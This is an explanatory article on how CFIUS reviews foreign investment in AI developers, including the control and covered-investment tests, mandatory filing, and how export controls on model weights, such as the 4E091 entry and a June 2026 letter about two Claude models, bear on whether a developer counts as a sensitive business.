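# CFIUS review and national security agreements for foreign investment in AI companies

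## What CFIUS is and how a review works

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies that reviews certain foreign investments in American businesses for risks to national security. The Secretary of the Treasury chairs it. CFIUS can clear a deal, clear it with conditions, or refer it to the President, who may prohibit it. CFIUS reviews only a small part of foreign investment in the country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026).

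AI companies raise very large sums, some of them from abroad, and in addition to a claim on profits, an investor may get a board seat, technical briefings or a say in how the company uses its technology. Much of what an outsider might want from such a company can be stored in files, including model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Copying the weights costs far less than training a leading model. Anyone with a copy and powerful enough computers can run the model without the developer's permission, and the developer has no sure way to get the copy back.

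In July 2026 CFIUS published a risk matrix, a table of the eight kinds of risk it most often finds in foreign investments. It lists the unauthorized transfer or use of sensitive technology and know-how under "technology transfer", and foreign access to sensitive technical data under "information security". The matrix doesn't mention AI or model weights, so applying it to them is an inference, though a fairly safe one. CFIUS also suggests that companies preparing a filing disclose any AI research by the American business, even research that has not yet led to a product. In *CFIUS at 50*, the law firm Kirkland & Ellis expects the committee to keep paying attention to developers of AI models and the companies that supply them with computing power and data.

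### Members and legal basis

The committee's nine voting members are the Secretaries of the Treasury, State, Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and Energy, the Attorney General, the US Trade Representative, and the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Labor are nonvoting members. The Secretary of Agriculture joins for deals that involve farmland or the food industry, and CFIUS lists five White House offices as observers, including the National Security Council.

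President Ford created the committee in 1975 with little power, when oil-exporting countries were rapidly buying American securities and some people suspected political motives. Its aim was to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions", according to a Treasury memorandum quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*. Its main job under the original order was to monitor foreign investment and coordinate policy on it. The National Archives' *Executive Order 11858* (1975) contains that order with later amendments. The committee met ten times between 1975 and 1980.

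Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment in 1988 in response to Japanese companies' purchases of American firms, including some in the defense industry. The amendment added section 721 to the Defense Production Act and gave the President power to block foreign takeovers. An early draft covered threats to "essential commerce" as well as to national security, but Congress removed the phrase after the Reagan administration objected that it would extend the law into economic policy. President Reagan then delegated the review of deals to CFIUS.

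The next overhaul came after Dubai Ports World, a state-controlled company from the United Arab Emirates, tried in 2006 to take over commercial operations at six American ports. CFIUS had approved the deal without a full investigation, and Congress reacted angrily. The Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007 put the committee itself into statute and required more reporting to Congress. Concern about Chinese investment in American technology companies prompted the latest major change, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA). Until then, CFIUS could review only deals that might give a foreigner control of a business. FIRRMA allowed it to review certain property deals as well, and some smaller stakes that carry rights of access or influence.

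### From filing to decision

A review usually starts when the buyer and the American business file with CFIUS. Filing is voluntary for most deals but mandatory for some that involve a foreign government's money or "critical technologies", a category based mostly on US export controls. The parties can choose between a short form and a long one.

The short form, called a declaration, is generally no more than five pages long and has no filing fee. CFIUS has 30 days to assess it. The committee can then clear the deal, ask for the long form, open a review on its own initiative, or tell the parties that it has too little information to reach a conclusion. Of the 140 declarations in 2025, CFIUS cleared 92, asked for the long form in 36 cases and could not reach a conclusion in 11. The parties withdrew the remaining one. Filing a declaration first risks losing time, because a request for the long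 form starts a new, longer review period. Kirkland & Ellis believes that parties who receive such a request usually spend more time overall than if they had filed the long form at the outset.

The long form, called a notice, includes any side agreements to the deal and personal details of the foreign buyer's directors, officers and larger owners. It may carry a fee that depends on the deal's value. Once Treasury staff find the notice complete, Treasury and a second agency lead a review of up to 45 days. The Director of National Intelligence has 30 days to supply a threat analysis, and the parties must answer questions within three business days unless they get an extension.

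If doubts remain, CFIUS opens an investigation of up to 45 more days. Under section 721, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2018), it must do so when it has found an unresolved threat. It must also investigate when a foreign government would gain control of the business, or when foreign control of critical infrastructure could harm national security, unless the Treasury Secretary and the head of the co-lead agency jointly determine that the deal will not harm national security. In "extraordinary circumstances" CFIUS can add 15 days. If it refers the deal to the President, who must then announce a decision within 15 days, the statutory process can take up to 120 days, including the initial review.

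Actual deals can take longer. The law firm Dechert, in its *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), tells clients to expect a notice to add three and a half to five months, counting preparation and the committee's comments on a draft. The statutory clock also stops whenever Congress lets the committee's funding lapse. Lapses in late 2025 and early 2026 held up active cases for more than 120 days in total.

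Parties can also restart the review by withdrawing a notice, with the committee's permission, and filing again. They withdrew 61 of the 207 notices filed in 2025, and refiled 51. CFIUS reported that in most instances it had told the parties that their deal posed a risk, and they wanted more time to consider the committee's conditions. They abandoned the other ten deals, three for commercial reasons and seven because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or the parties would not accept the ones it proposed.

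A notice can end in clearance, clearance with a national security agreement (binding conditions meant to reduce the risk), abandonment by the parties, or referral to the President. For notices filed from 2022 to 2024, CFIUS reports that it cleared 82 percent of transactions without conditions and 13 percent with them, that the parties abandoned 5 percent, and that 0.3 percent went to the President. Most of the deals that CFIUS stops never reach a presidential prohibition, because parties who expect one tend to abandon the deal first.

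### How CFIUS weighs a risk

Before it suspends a deal, imposes conditions or refers the matter to the President, CFIUS must complete an analysis in three parts. CFIUS defines them as follows:

- **Threat** is a function of the foreign person's intent and capability to impair national security.
- **Vulnerability** is the extent to which the nature of the American business leaves national security open to harm.
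- **Consequence** is the effect that could reasonably follow if the foreign person exploited the vulnerability.

Suppose a foreign fund wants a stake in a company that trains large models. The threat depends on who is behind the fund, whether they want to use the company's technology against the United States, and whether they could get it. The vulnerability depends on the company, for instance on whether its models have military uses and how many people can access the weights. The consequence depends on what someone could do with the weights. The risk might be small if the same fund invested in a bakery, or if a different investor bought into the AI company. CFIUS therefore decides case by case, and one investor's clearance is weak evidence that another will be cleared.

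The analysis must rest on credible evidence. CFIUS must also find that other laws do not give the government adequate means to address the problem. If they do, CFIUS clears the deal and relies on those laws.

### Safe harbor and confidentiality

Parties file voluntarily largely because clearance brings a "safe harbor". Once CFIUS has finished with a deal, neither the committee nor the President will reopen it except in narrow circumstances. These include cases where a party gave false or incomplete material information, or materially breached a security agreement. For a breach, the agency monitoring the agreement must certify it and CFIUS must find no other adequate remedy. Companies regarded clearance as final until 2006, when CFIUS let the French company Alcatel buy the American telecommunications firm Lucent but reserved the right to reopen the case if the companies broke their security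 agreement. Business groups protested without success.

If the parties to a reviewable deal never file with CFIUS, the deal has no safe harbor, and CFIUS can review it years after it closes.

Section 721 also bars the government from publishing what parties file and exempts the material from the Freedom of Information Act. Exceptions include disclosure in court proceedings, to Congress, and to allied governments where national security requires it. CFIUS will not confirm that it has received a filing. Its annual report gives totals by industry and by the investor's country, but it does not name cleared deals or have a category for AI. A model developer could appear under software publishing, computer systems design, or scientific research. The public therefore learns about an AI case mainly when the companies talk, reporters find out, or the President issues an order.

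### The President's power to prohibit

Before the President may suspend or prohibit a deal, or order a buyer to sell what it has already bought, he must find credible evidence that the foreign investor "might take action that threatens to impair the national security". He must also find that no other law, apart from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (the basis of most US sanctions), gives him adequate and appropriate authority to protect national security in the case.

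The word "might" makes the evidence test fairly easy to meet, since the President does not have to show that the investor has done or plans to do anything wrong. The first prohibition, in 1990, shows how the two findings can be related. President George H. W. Bush ordered a Chinese state aerospace company, CATIC, to give up MAMCO, a Seattle maker of aircraft parts. The worry was that owning MAMCO could give CATIC technology for which it would otherwise have needed an export license.

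Courts may not review the President's findings or his decision to block a deal. Other challenges to actions under section 721 can go only to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. The President can have the Attorney General sue in federal district court to enforce an order.

Presidents rarely prohibit a deal. The Congressional Research Service counts 11 prohibitions between 1990 and August 2026, most of them in the past decade. Four concerned semiconductor businesses, and none concerned a developer of AI models. By comparison, CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025 alone (207 notices and 140 declarations) and investigated 114 of the notices. The number of separate deals was lower, because a refiled notice counts twice.

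Two of the 11 orders never took full effect. One, from 2020, targeted the purchase of the video app Musical.ly by ByteDance, the Chinese company that merged it into TikTok. The other was President Biden's January 2025 order against the sale of U.S. Steel to Nippon Steel of Japan. President Trump had CFIUS review that deal again, then allowed it under a national security agreement that gives the US government some rights in the company.

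Even when a divestment order stands, the government may have to sue to enforce it. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, an American maker of audiovisual equipment. Suirui had bought Jupiter in 2020, so it had already owned the business and whatever technical knowledge came with it for five years. Suirui did not comply with the order, and the Justice Department sued. According to Kirkland & Ellis, the court has rejected the due process objections of Suirui's parent company and granted a preliminary injunction to move the sale forward, but the case is still open.

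## How small, non-controlling stakes came under review

Until 2018, CFIUS could review only investments that gave a foreign investor control of a business. That control test still applies to every kind of business, including AI developers, but FIRRMA added a separate test for smaller stakes in a narrower set of businesses. The new test depends much less on the size of the stake than on what the investor may learn and influence.

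### What counts as control

The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) put most of FIRRMA's changes to investment review into effect but left the definition of control, now at 31 CFR 800.208, almost unchanged. Control is the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters" affecting a company, whether or not the investor uses it. The power can come from a majority of the votes or a dominant minority of them. It can also come from board seats, proxy votes, a special share, a contract, or an informal arrangement with other shareholders to act together.

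Important matters include selling the company's main assets, merging or dissolving it, closing a research facility, approving the budget, ending a significant contract, and appointing or dismissing senior managers. They also include the company's policy on non-public technical information and the hiring and firing of employees who have access to sensitive technology. At an AI company, someone with power over either of these last two could probably influence who gets to handle the model weights.

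A deal that could give a foreign person this kind of power over any US business is a "covered control transaction". No fixed ownership percentage determines control. In Treasury's examples, a foreign private equity fund that buys 7 percent of a company controls it if the fund also gets the right to terminate significant contracts. An investor with 9 percent has control if it can veto important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives. But an investor with 13 percent and one of seven board seats doesn't have control if its only other rights are standard protections for minority shareholders, such as the right to buy more shares when the company issues new ones.

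Buying a stake of 10 percent or less is not a covered control transaction if the investor acts "solely for the purpose of passive investment". An investor who negotiates a board seat isn't passive in this sense, however small the stake.

The 13 percent example resembles an ordinary venture capital deal. A startup sells a minority stake in each funding round, and a lead investor often wants a board seat and regular updates on the company's progress. Before 2018, CFIUS had no power to review such a purchase because the investor couldn't decide anything alone, even though the investor might learn a great deal about the company's technology.

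### What Congress knew about the gap

The best-known evidence came from *China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (Brown and Singh, 2018), a study for the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies. Brown and Singh found that Chinese investors took part in 10 to 16 percent of all venture deals between 2015 and 2017, up from an average of 6 percent for 2010 to 2015. They invested in the same fields as American firms, including AI, robotics and autonomous vehicles.

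Brown and Singh argued that the government had no good way to respond. It didn't monitor venture investing. CFIUS reviewed about 150 transactions a year and had no authority over minority investments or joint ventures that left Americans in control. Export controls applied mostly to products, and a young startup might not have a product yet or any staff who understood the rules.

The study influenced the debate well before it was published. According to the research group MacroPolo (2018), it circulated inside the government in early 2017 and became public in March 2018. The Senate Banking Committee's record of a September 2017 hearing, *Examining the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2017), lists a document with the study's title among its additional material.

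Neurala, a Boston AI startup, sold a minority stake to Haiyin Capital, a Chinese fund supported by the state-run Everbright Group, according to Defense News' *DoD concerned with Chinese investments in US high tech startups* (2017). Neurala had earlier demonstrated its technology to the US Air Force. The investment shows that Chinese state-backed money was reaching AI companies of interest to the American military, though it is not by itself evidence that Haiyin obtained Neurala's technology.

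The Senate committee held another hearing on January 25, 2018, with three administration witnesses, according to *White House Support for CFIUS Reform* (2018), a client note from the law firm Covington. One witness, Assistant Secretary of the Treasury Heath Tarbert, told the senators that CFIUS had identified security risks in some deals it had no authority to review, including investments that were not passive but stopped short of control (*Testimony of the Honorable Heath P. Tarbert Assistant Secretary of the Treasury*). Tarbert added that some parties might be deliberately structuring deals to fall just below the control threshold.

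This evidence shows the gap in the law more clearly than any resulting harm. The definition of control plainly left out many venture stakes. But a count of deals can't show what the investors learned or where the information went, and Tarbert named no transactions. Brown and Singh did describe cases that combined investment with other methods, such as hacking and commercial pressure, but they acknowledged that they had too few examples to call this a standard practice. Congress was therefore acting partly on a reasonable suspicion, because investors with board seats and technical access can acquire know-how, and nobody in government was checking which investors had such seats and access.

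### The pilot program

FIRRMA became law on August 13, 2018. Much of its new authority had to wait for regulations, but Congress allowed CFIUS to test parts of it first. On November 10, 2018, Treasury started a pilot program that let CFIUS review some non-controlling investments in businesses that worked with critical technologies in listed industries. The program also made filing mandatory for the deals it covered, whether or not they gave the investor control. Until then, CFIUS had relied on voluntary filings and its own searches.

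The law required the pilot to end by March 5, 2020. Treasury replaced it with permanent rules on February 13, 2020, and at first kept the mandatory filing requirement for listed industries. The 27 industries were identified by standard industry codes, according to McCarter & English's *CFIUS Final Rule Weds Declaration Requirements for Critical Technology Transactions* (2020). Companies had complained that it was hard to tell whether a listed code covered their work. Treasury dropped the codes in October 2020 and tied the requirement to export controls instead.

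### The covered investment test

The permanent rules call a reviewable non-controlling stake a "covered investment". Under 31 CFR 800.211, it is a direct or indirect purchase of equity by a foreign person that meets all of these conditions:

- The company is a TID US business, and the investor doesn't directly hold more than half of its votes or have the right to appoint more than half of its board.
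- The purchase is not a covered control transaction.
- The buyer is not an "excepted investor", a status open to some investors from a few close US allies.
- The investment gives the buyer at least one of the following: access to material nonpublic technical information that the company possesses; a seat or observer seat on its board, or the right to nominate someone to the board; or involvement, other than by voting shares, in certain substantive decisions.

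TID stands for technology, infrastructure and data. A company is a TID US business if it produces, designs, tests, manufactures, fabricates or develops critical technologies. It also qualifies if it performs specified functions for listed critical infrastructure, such as operating certain pipelines or internet exchange points, or if it maintains or collects sensitive personal data of US citizens. Whether an AI developer works with critical technologies depends mostly on export controls rather than on how important its models are.

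For critical technologies, **material nonpublic technical information** is information that isn't publicly available and is necessary to design, develop, test or produce the technology, including processes, techniques and methods. For critical infrastructure, it is non-public knowledge of the infrastructure's design, location or operation, including its security weaknesses. The term doesn't cover figures on a company's financial performance.

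Treasury gives an example of an investor who will receive a notice when a company finishes a prototype. The notice contains no technical details, so it doesn't give the investor the kind of access that the test requires. Access to the private source code of an industrial control system for a major oil pipeline does count. Treasury also declined to limit the test to investors who actually look at the information, so access that comes with the investment counts regardless of whether or when they use it.

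The definition can exclude valuable information held by AI companies. Suppose a developer is a TID US business only because it holds sensitive personal data. Its secret training methods aren't necessary to produce a critical technology and don't describe critical infrastructure, so access to them wouldn't make an investment in the company a covered one.

**Board rights** are easier to identify. A full seat counts, and so does a nonvoting observer seat. The right to nominate a director counts even if the nominee might not be elected. Treasury also treats an investment as covered if the foreign investor may nominate a director of a parent company whose wholly owned subsidiary makes the critical technology.

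**Involvement** means the right or ability to participate in a decision, whether or not the investor uses it. It covers both vetoes and advice to the person who decides. "Substantive decisionmaking" is the process for deciding significant matters, such as the research budget, corporate strategy, major contracts, cybersecurity and access to technology. It excludes administrative decisions.

An investor's involvement in important decisions makes its stake a covered investment only if those decisions concern the use, development, acquisition or release of critical technologies; the management, operation, manufacture or supply of covered infrastructure; or the handling of sensitive personal data. In one of Treasury's examples, an investor's 4 percent stake in a company is a covered investment because the investor has the right to be consulted before the company licenses a critical technology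 to others.

The test for whether CFIUS can review a non-controlling investment does not depend on the price or the percentage acquired, so it can cover a small stake and exclude a very large one. Commenters asked Treasury to exempt deals below some minimum investment or company revenue, and it refused. CFIUS does consider the size of an investment when it assesses the risk.

### Investing through a fund

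Much of the money in venture capital funds comes from limited partners, such as pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, while a general partner chooses the investments. A limited partner often has no direct relationship with the startups the fund invests in, but it may have a seat on the fund's advisory committee. This raises the question of whether the seat makes the partner's indirect stake in a startup a covered investment.

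FIRRMA contains an exception for this situation. A foreign limited partner's seat on an advisory board or committee doesn't make the indirect stake a covered investment if these conditions hold:

- A general partner who is not a foreign person manages the fund exclusively.
- The committee can't control the fund's investments or the general partner's decisions about the companies it invests in.
- The foreign partner can't otherwise control the fund. For instance, it can't dismiss the general partner, or set the general partner's pay, on its own.
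- The foreign partner gets no material nonpublic technical information through the committee, and the investment gives it none of the access, board rights or involvement in the covered investment test.

The committee may normally waive a conflict of interest without losing the exception. An investment that fails a condition isn't automatically reviewable. Treasury says CFIUS would then have to consider the facts of the case.

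Suppose a foreign sovereign fund supplies 30 percent of the money in an American venture fund, which buys a stake in an AI developer. If the sovereign fund only receives its share of the returns, its indirect stake isn't a covered investment. If the general partner gives the sovereign fund the developer's confidential technical information, that indirect stake may become a covered investment, even though the venture fund's own purchase needs no review. A state-owned fund that manages its own investments can't use the exception, because a foreign person is making the decisions.

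### Later changes and evasion

CFIUS can review a change in a foreign investor's rights if the change could create control or a covered investment, even if the investor buys no more shares. For example, if a foreign investor owns 10 percent of a TID US business with no special rights and the company later gives it a board seat, CFIUS can review that change.

Whether a later share purchase is a covered investment can depend on whether it gives the investor new rights. In an example from Treasury, an investor whose 4 percent stake and observer seat CFIUS had already cleared buys another 5 percent with no new rights. The second purchase is not a covered investment, but it would be if the shares came with the right to appoint a director. By contrast, once CFIUS has cleared an investor's direct control of a company, that investor can generally buy the rest of the company without another review.

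Companies can also raise money through securities that convert into shares later. CFIUS may wait until conversion to consider the rights the investor would then receive. It may consider them earlier if conversion is imminent, if the investor can decide when to convert, or if the parties can already work out what the investor will get. Any rights the investor has from the start count immediately. An ordinary loan isn't reviewable on its own, but a loan that comes with a board seat and a share of dividends may be.

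Congress told the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies and control their export. If the department adds a technology to its list after the parties to an investment have signed a binding agreement, the new control doesn't make that investment a covered one. An investor could therefore buy into a developer before its technology becomes controlled and keep an observer seat afterward, if nothing else made the developer a TID US business at the time. A later increase in the investor's rights could still lead to a review.

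FIRRMA also covers any arrangement "designed or intended to evade or circumvent" section 721. In Treasury's example, a foreign company gives money to a US citizen, who secretly buys shares on its behalf. CFIUS can review the purchase even though the buyer on paper is American. But it would be strange to call it evasion when an investor really gives up the board seat and the technical access, because the investment then lacks the features that the test covers. Cases are harder when the investor gives up a right on paper but receives the same thing informally.

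### When filing is mandatory

Filing with CFIUS is generally voluntary, but it is mandatory for some deals involving foreign governments or critical technologies. The parties to those deals must file either a short declaration or a longer notice at least 30 days before completion. *Mandatory declarations*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets out both requirements.

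The government requirement depends on two percentages:

- The foreign investor must be acquiring at least 25 percent of the votes in a TID US business.
- The national or subnational governments of a single foreign state, other than an excepted one, must hold at least 49 percent of the votes in the investor.

Treasury counts indirect ownership, and it treats a company that owns at least half of another as owning all of it. Suppose a foreign state owns 75 percent of a parent company, which owns 51 percent of the investor. The state's interest in the investor counts as 75 percent, which is above the threshold. If the parent owned only 49 percent of the investor, the state's interest would be 75 percent of 49 percent, or 36.75 percent, and the government requirement wouldn't apply.

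If a general partner directs a fund's activities, only the government's interest in the general partner counts toward the 49 percent test. A government could supply nearly all of the fund's money as a limited partner without meeting the test.

While FIRRMA was still a bill, Richard Ashooh, an Assistant Secretary of Commerce, told a House subcommittee that the 25 percent figure was too high and that parties could structure deals to avoid it, according to FindKnowDo's *House Subcommittee Continues Evaluation of CFIUS Reform Bill*. His concern seems well founded for large AI companies, where a stake of even a few percent can cost billions of dollars.

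The critical technology requirement has no minimum stake in the American company. It applies to a covered control transaction or a covered investment if the company would need US government authorization to export its critical technology to the investor, or to anyone who holds at least 25 percent of the votes in the investor. The parties must apply this test as if the investor were the end user, even if no export is planned.

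A license exception under the export rules usually doesn't change this calculation, but CFIUS recognizes a few, including one for certain encryption products. The technology requirement doesn't apply to companies that are TID US businesses only because of infrastructure or personal data.

The Treasury Department introduced this approach in its second rule titled *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020). One commenter wanted to check only owners with at least 50 percent of the investor. Treasury kept the figure at 25 percent because owners below 50 percent might still have significant influence over the American company and its technology. The current regulation still includes two examples based on the old industry codes, and these examples can mislead readers about when filing is mandatory.

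### A 4 percent stake in an AI developer

Suppose a fund wholly owned by a foreign state pays $2 billion for 4 percent of an AI developer worth $50 billion. The fund is not an excepted investor, and it has no arrangement with other shareholders. In version A, the fund gets no special rights. In version B, it gets an observer seat on the board. In version C, it gets no seat but has access to the developer's confidential training methods.

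None of these versions gives the fund control. An observer can listen but can't make decisions, and knowing how a model was trained doesn't give the fund power over the company. The outcome therefore depends on the covered investment test.

| Version | Developer is a TID US business | Developer is not a TID US business |
|---|---|---|
| A: no special rights | Not reviewable | Not reviewable |
| B: observer seat | Reviewable | Not reviewable |
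| C: access to training methods | Reviewable if the methods are necessary to develop or produce a critical technology | Not reviewable |

Version C needs the extra condition because technical information is defined narrowly. If the developer is a TID US business only because it holds personal data, access to its training methods doesn't make the stake reviewable, but an observer seat does. This is strange if the worry is that a foreign state will learn how to build a powerful model. A board observer might hear little about training, while access to the methods could save a competitor a lot of work.

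The fund would not have to file under the government requirement in any version. A foreign state owns all of the fund, but the fund is buying only 4 percent of the developer. The requirement starts at 25 percent, a stake that would cost $12.5 billion at the same valuation. In versions B and C, filing could still be mandatory under the technology requirement, depending on whether the developer would need authorization to export its critical technology to the fund or to the state that owns it.

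The outcomes in the table do not depend on the amount invested. If the fund paid $50 million for 0.1 percent of the same TID developer and received an observer seat, CFIUS could review the purchase. CFIUS could not review the $2 billion stake in version A unless the fund's rights changed or the arrangement was a way around the law.

### Rights, size and informal influence

There is a good case for giving an investor's rights more weight than the size of the stake. A small investor with technical access may quickly learn a company's training methods, which owning stock alone doesn't reveal. Rights are usually written down, so lawyers can check them before a deal closes. Companies can still raise foreign money without a review if they refuse investors the access that causes concern. A rule covering every large investment would include many passive shareholders and still miss cheap stakes in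 startups like Neurala.

The objection is that a powerful investor may not need a formal right. A company that expects to need another $2 billion next year has a reason to answer its largest investors' questions, even if no contract requires it to. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2022), a think tank, similarly argues that Chinese limited partners in private equity and venture funds gain access to technology and "tremendous influence" without CFIUS review.

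The Chinese company Alibaba was both a large investor in Quixey, a Silicon Valley startup, and one of its most important customers. According to Brown and Singh, Alibaba refused to pay for custom work, and Quixey ran short of cash. Alibaba then used the shortage to negotiate favorable financing terms, which put it in a better position to bid for the startup or its technology later. The financial pressure came from an unpaid contract, so a test of shareholder rights would have missed at least that part of the relationship.

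The rules do leave CFIUS some room to deal with informal influence. The definition of control includes informal arrangements among shareholders. If five foreign investors together own half of a company and have an unwritten understanding that they will vote as a group, Treasury says that they control it. The definition of involvement covers an "ability" to participate as well as a right. If an investment gives a fund the practical ability to advise managers on releasing a critical technology, the deal shouldn't fall outside the test just because the contract has no clause saying so.

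This helps only if CFIUS finds out. Parties decide for themselves whether their deal is passive, and they normally have no reason to file if they think it is. The fund in version A could close its purchase without telling CFIUS and start calling the developer's chief executive a year later. CFIUS would then have to discover the calls and decide whether they amounted to access or involvement that came with the investment, rather than ordinary conversation with a shareholder. For that reason, the objection is strongest against very large stakes in companies that keep needing money, as many AI developers do. Even so, a size threshold would only bring such a stake to CFIUS's attention, and CFIUS would still have to judge how much influence the money was likely to buy.

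## When an AI company counts as a sensitive business

When a foreign investor gets an observer seat or access to technical information but not control, CFIUS can review the deal only if the company is a TID US business. An AI developer can qualify because of critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The definitions don't name AI models, but from January 2025 to November 2026, an export rule that the government never enforced probably made the weights of the largest closed models a critical technology.

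### The critical technologies definition

CFIUS doesn't decide for itself which technologies are critical. It borrows from lists that other agencies keep, mostly for export control. The definition at 31 CFR 800.215, which appears in the eCFR's *Critical technologies*, covers:

- weapons, other defense articles and defense services on the US Munitions List;
- items on the Commerce Control List that the Commerce Department controls under multilateral agreements (for national security or missile technology, for example), or for reasons of regional stability or surreptitious listening;
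- nuclear equipment, materials, software and technology under two sets of nuclear export rules;
- certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents;
- "emerging and foundational technologies" that the government controls under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

The Commerce Control List is a catalog of goods, software and technology, many of which have both civilian and military uses. Each entry has a classification number and one or more reasons for control. CFIUS doesn't treat an item as a critical technology if Commerce controls it only for certain reasons, such as anti-terrorism.

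An AI company could fall into several of these categories for reasons other than its models. A contractor that adapts AI for a weapons system may be making a defense article. A company that designs its own advanced AI chips is working on a product that Commerce controls for regional stability. Some encryption software is on the Commerce list for national security reasons, so a developer could qualify because of a security feature in its product. A company that uses AI to develop drugs might keep a listed toxin in its laboratory.

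A developer doesn't become a TID US business just by using a critical technology, for example by renting 100,000 advanced chips to train a model.

### The export control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the debate about the rule concerned chips, but it also added model weights to the Commerce Control List for the first time, under classification 4E091.

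The export control entry covered the parameters of models trained with 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) or more operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the control did not cover closed models below the threshold or open-weight models of any size. Exporters would need a license for every destination, with exceptions for some low-risk ones. The rule also covered certain weights produced abroad with chips that depend on American technology.

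The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to keep the most advanced models from spreading in ways that would harm national security and foreign policy. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* made regional stability the formal reason for control, placing the license requirement for model weights in that section of the export regulations. CFIUS's definition of critical technologies includes items on the Commerce Control List that are controlled for regional stability. A company that had developed a closed model above the threshold therefore appeared to become a TID US business without any action by CFIUS.

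BIS had given companies until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it in the meantime. Many people took the announcement as the rescission itself. For example, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay from June 2026, treats the rule as rescinded in May 2025.

A year after Commerce announced that it was rescinding the framework, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, considered whether Commerce should have submitted that announcement to Congress. GAO found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained in effect until Commerce finished the formal process of removing it. Commerce had told GAO that the framework was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Commerce used the word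 "announced" for the rescission in one version of its press release and "initiated" in another, and explained that it had only begun the process.

BIS finally removed the rule through an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The removal included 4E091, the entry for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS didn't replace that entry, and the new rule concentrates on chips and remote access to computing power. The original rule "has never been enforced", according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

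### What this meant for mandatory filing

Because 4E091 applied to every destination, a developer of such a model would have needed authorization to export its weights to almost any foreign investor. If the investor took an observer seat, the parties would therefore have had to file with CFIUS, even for investors from most friendly countries. BIS had created a license exception for some exports of weights, but it isn't among the few listed in the eCFR's filing rule.

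The public record doesn't make clear whether CFIUS expected anyone to file under this reading of the two sets of regulations between May 2025 and November 2026. A company could argue that it didn't "need" authorization when the responsible department had said publicly that it would not ask for any. The argument that it did seems stronger under the letter of the law, because CFIUS's definition depends on whether and why an item is on the list, not on whether the requirement is enforced.

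After GAO's decision, the law firm Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their exports of chips and covered weights against the leftover rule, and pointed out that the government has five years to bring an export case. Investors had a similar problem. A fund that bought an observer seat at a leading developer in early 2026 and didn't file may have missed a mandatory filing.

Since November 19, 2026, model weights have not had their own entry on the Commerce list, however capable the model. In new deals, a developer's weights therefore don't count as a critical technology under 4E091, though the developer may still have other critical technologies.

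### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Commerce can also control a technology without listing it. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license for any export of Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

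Commerce used an "is informed" letter, by which BIS notifies a particular company that it needs a license for particular transactions. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the legal grounds were a power in the Export Control Reform Act to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies (50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)) and a regulation about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services (15 CFR 744.22(b)).

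An export control expert told the Miami Herald that Commerce had never used the emerging-technology power before. Commerce exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 requirement on June 26, then dropped the whole requirement on June 30. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter that ended it, in which Commerce wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model.

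The public record doesn't settle whether the letter made the two models critical technologies for CFIUS, and Mayer Brown's analysis doesn't address the question. There is a textual argument that it did. Section 4817 is the U.S. Code number for section 1758, and CFIUS's definition includes emerging technologies that the government controls under that section, without requiring them to be on the Commerce Control List.

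There are also good reasons for doubt:

- The military-intelligence regulation isn't part of CFIUS's definition, so a control that rested on it alone wouldn't count.
- The Export Control Reform Act provides for an interagency process to identify emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.
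- Other lawyers questioned whether Commerce had the authority at all. An Anthropic customer sued on June 23, arguing that it didn't. Members of Congress asked Commerce to confirm its legal basis, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

Even on the generous reading, the letter had little effect. Commerce named two models from one company and lifted the control after 18 days, so the letter did not change the status of model weights in general. It may not have changed much for Anthropic either, because the old entry for weights was still formally on the list in June 2026. If Anthropic had trained the two models with at least 10^26 operations, their weights were probably critical technologies before the letter.

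Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could control AI models in the future by setting technical thresholds and publishing them under a temporary classification on the Commerce Control List. A published control would apply to every developer whose models met the thresholds. If Commerce cited regional stability as the reason for the control, CFIUS's definition of critical technologies would probably cover those models too.

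### Deemed exports

The June letter applied to people inside the United States because of the **deemed export** rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the export rules treat this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, releasing controlled technology to an engineer from Brazil in San Francisco counts as exporting it to Brazil. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

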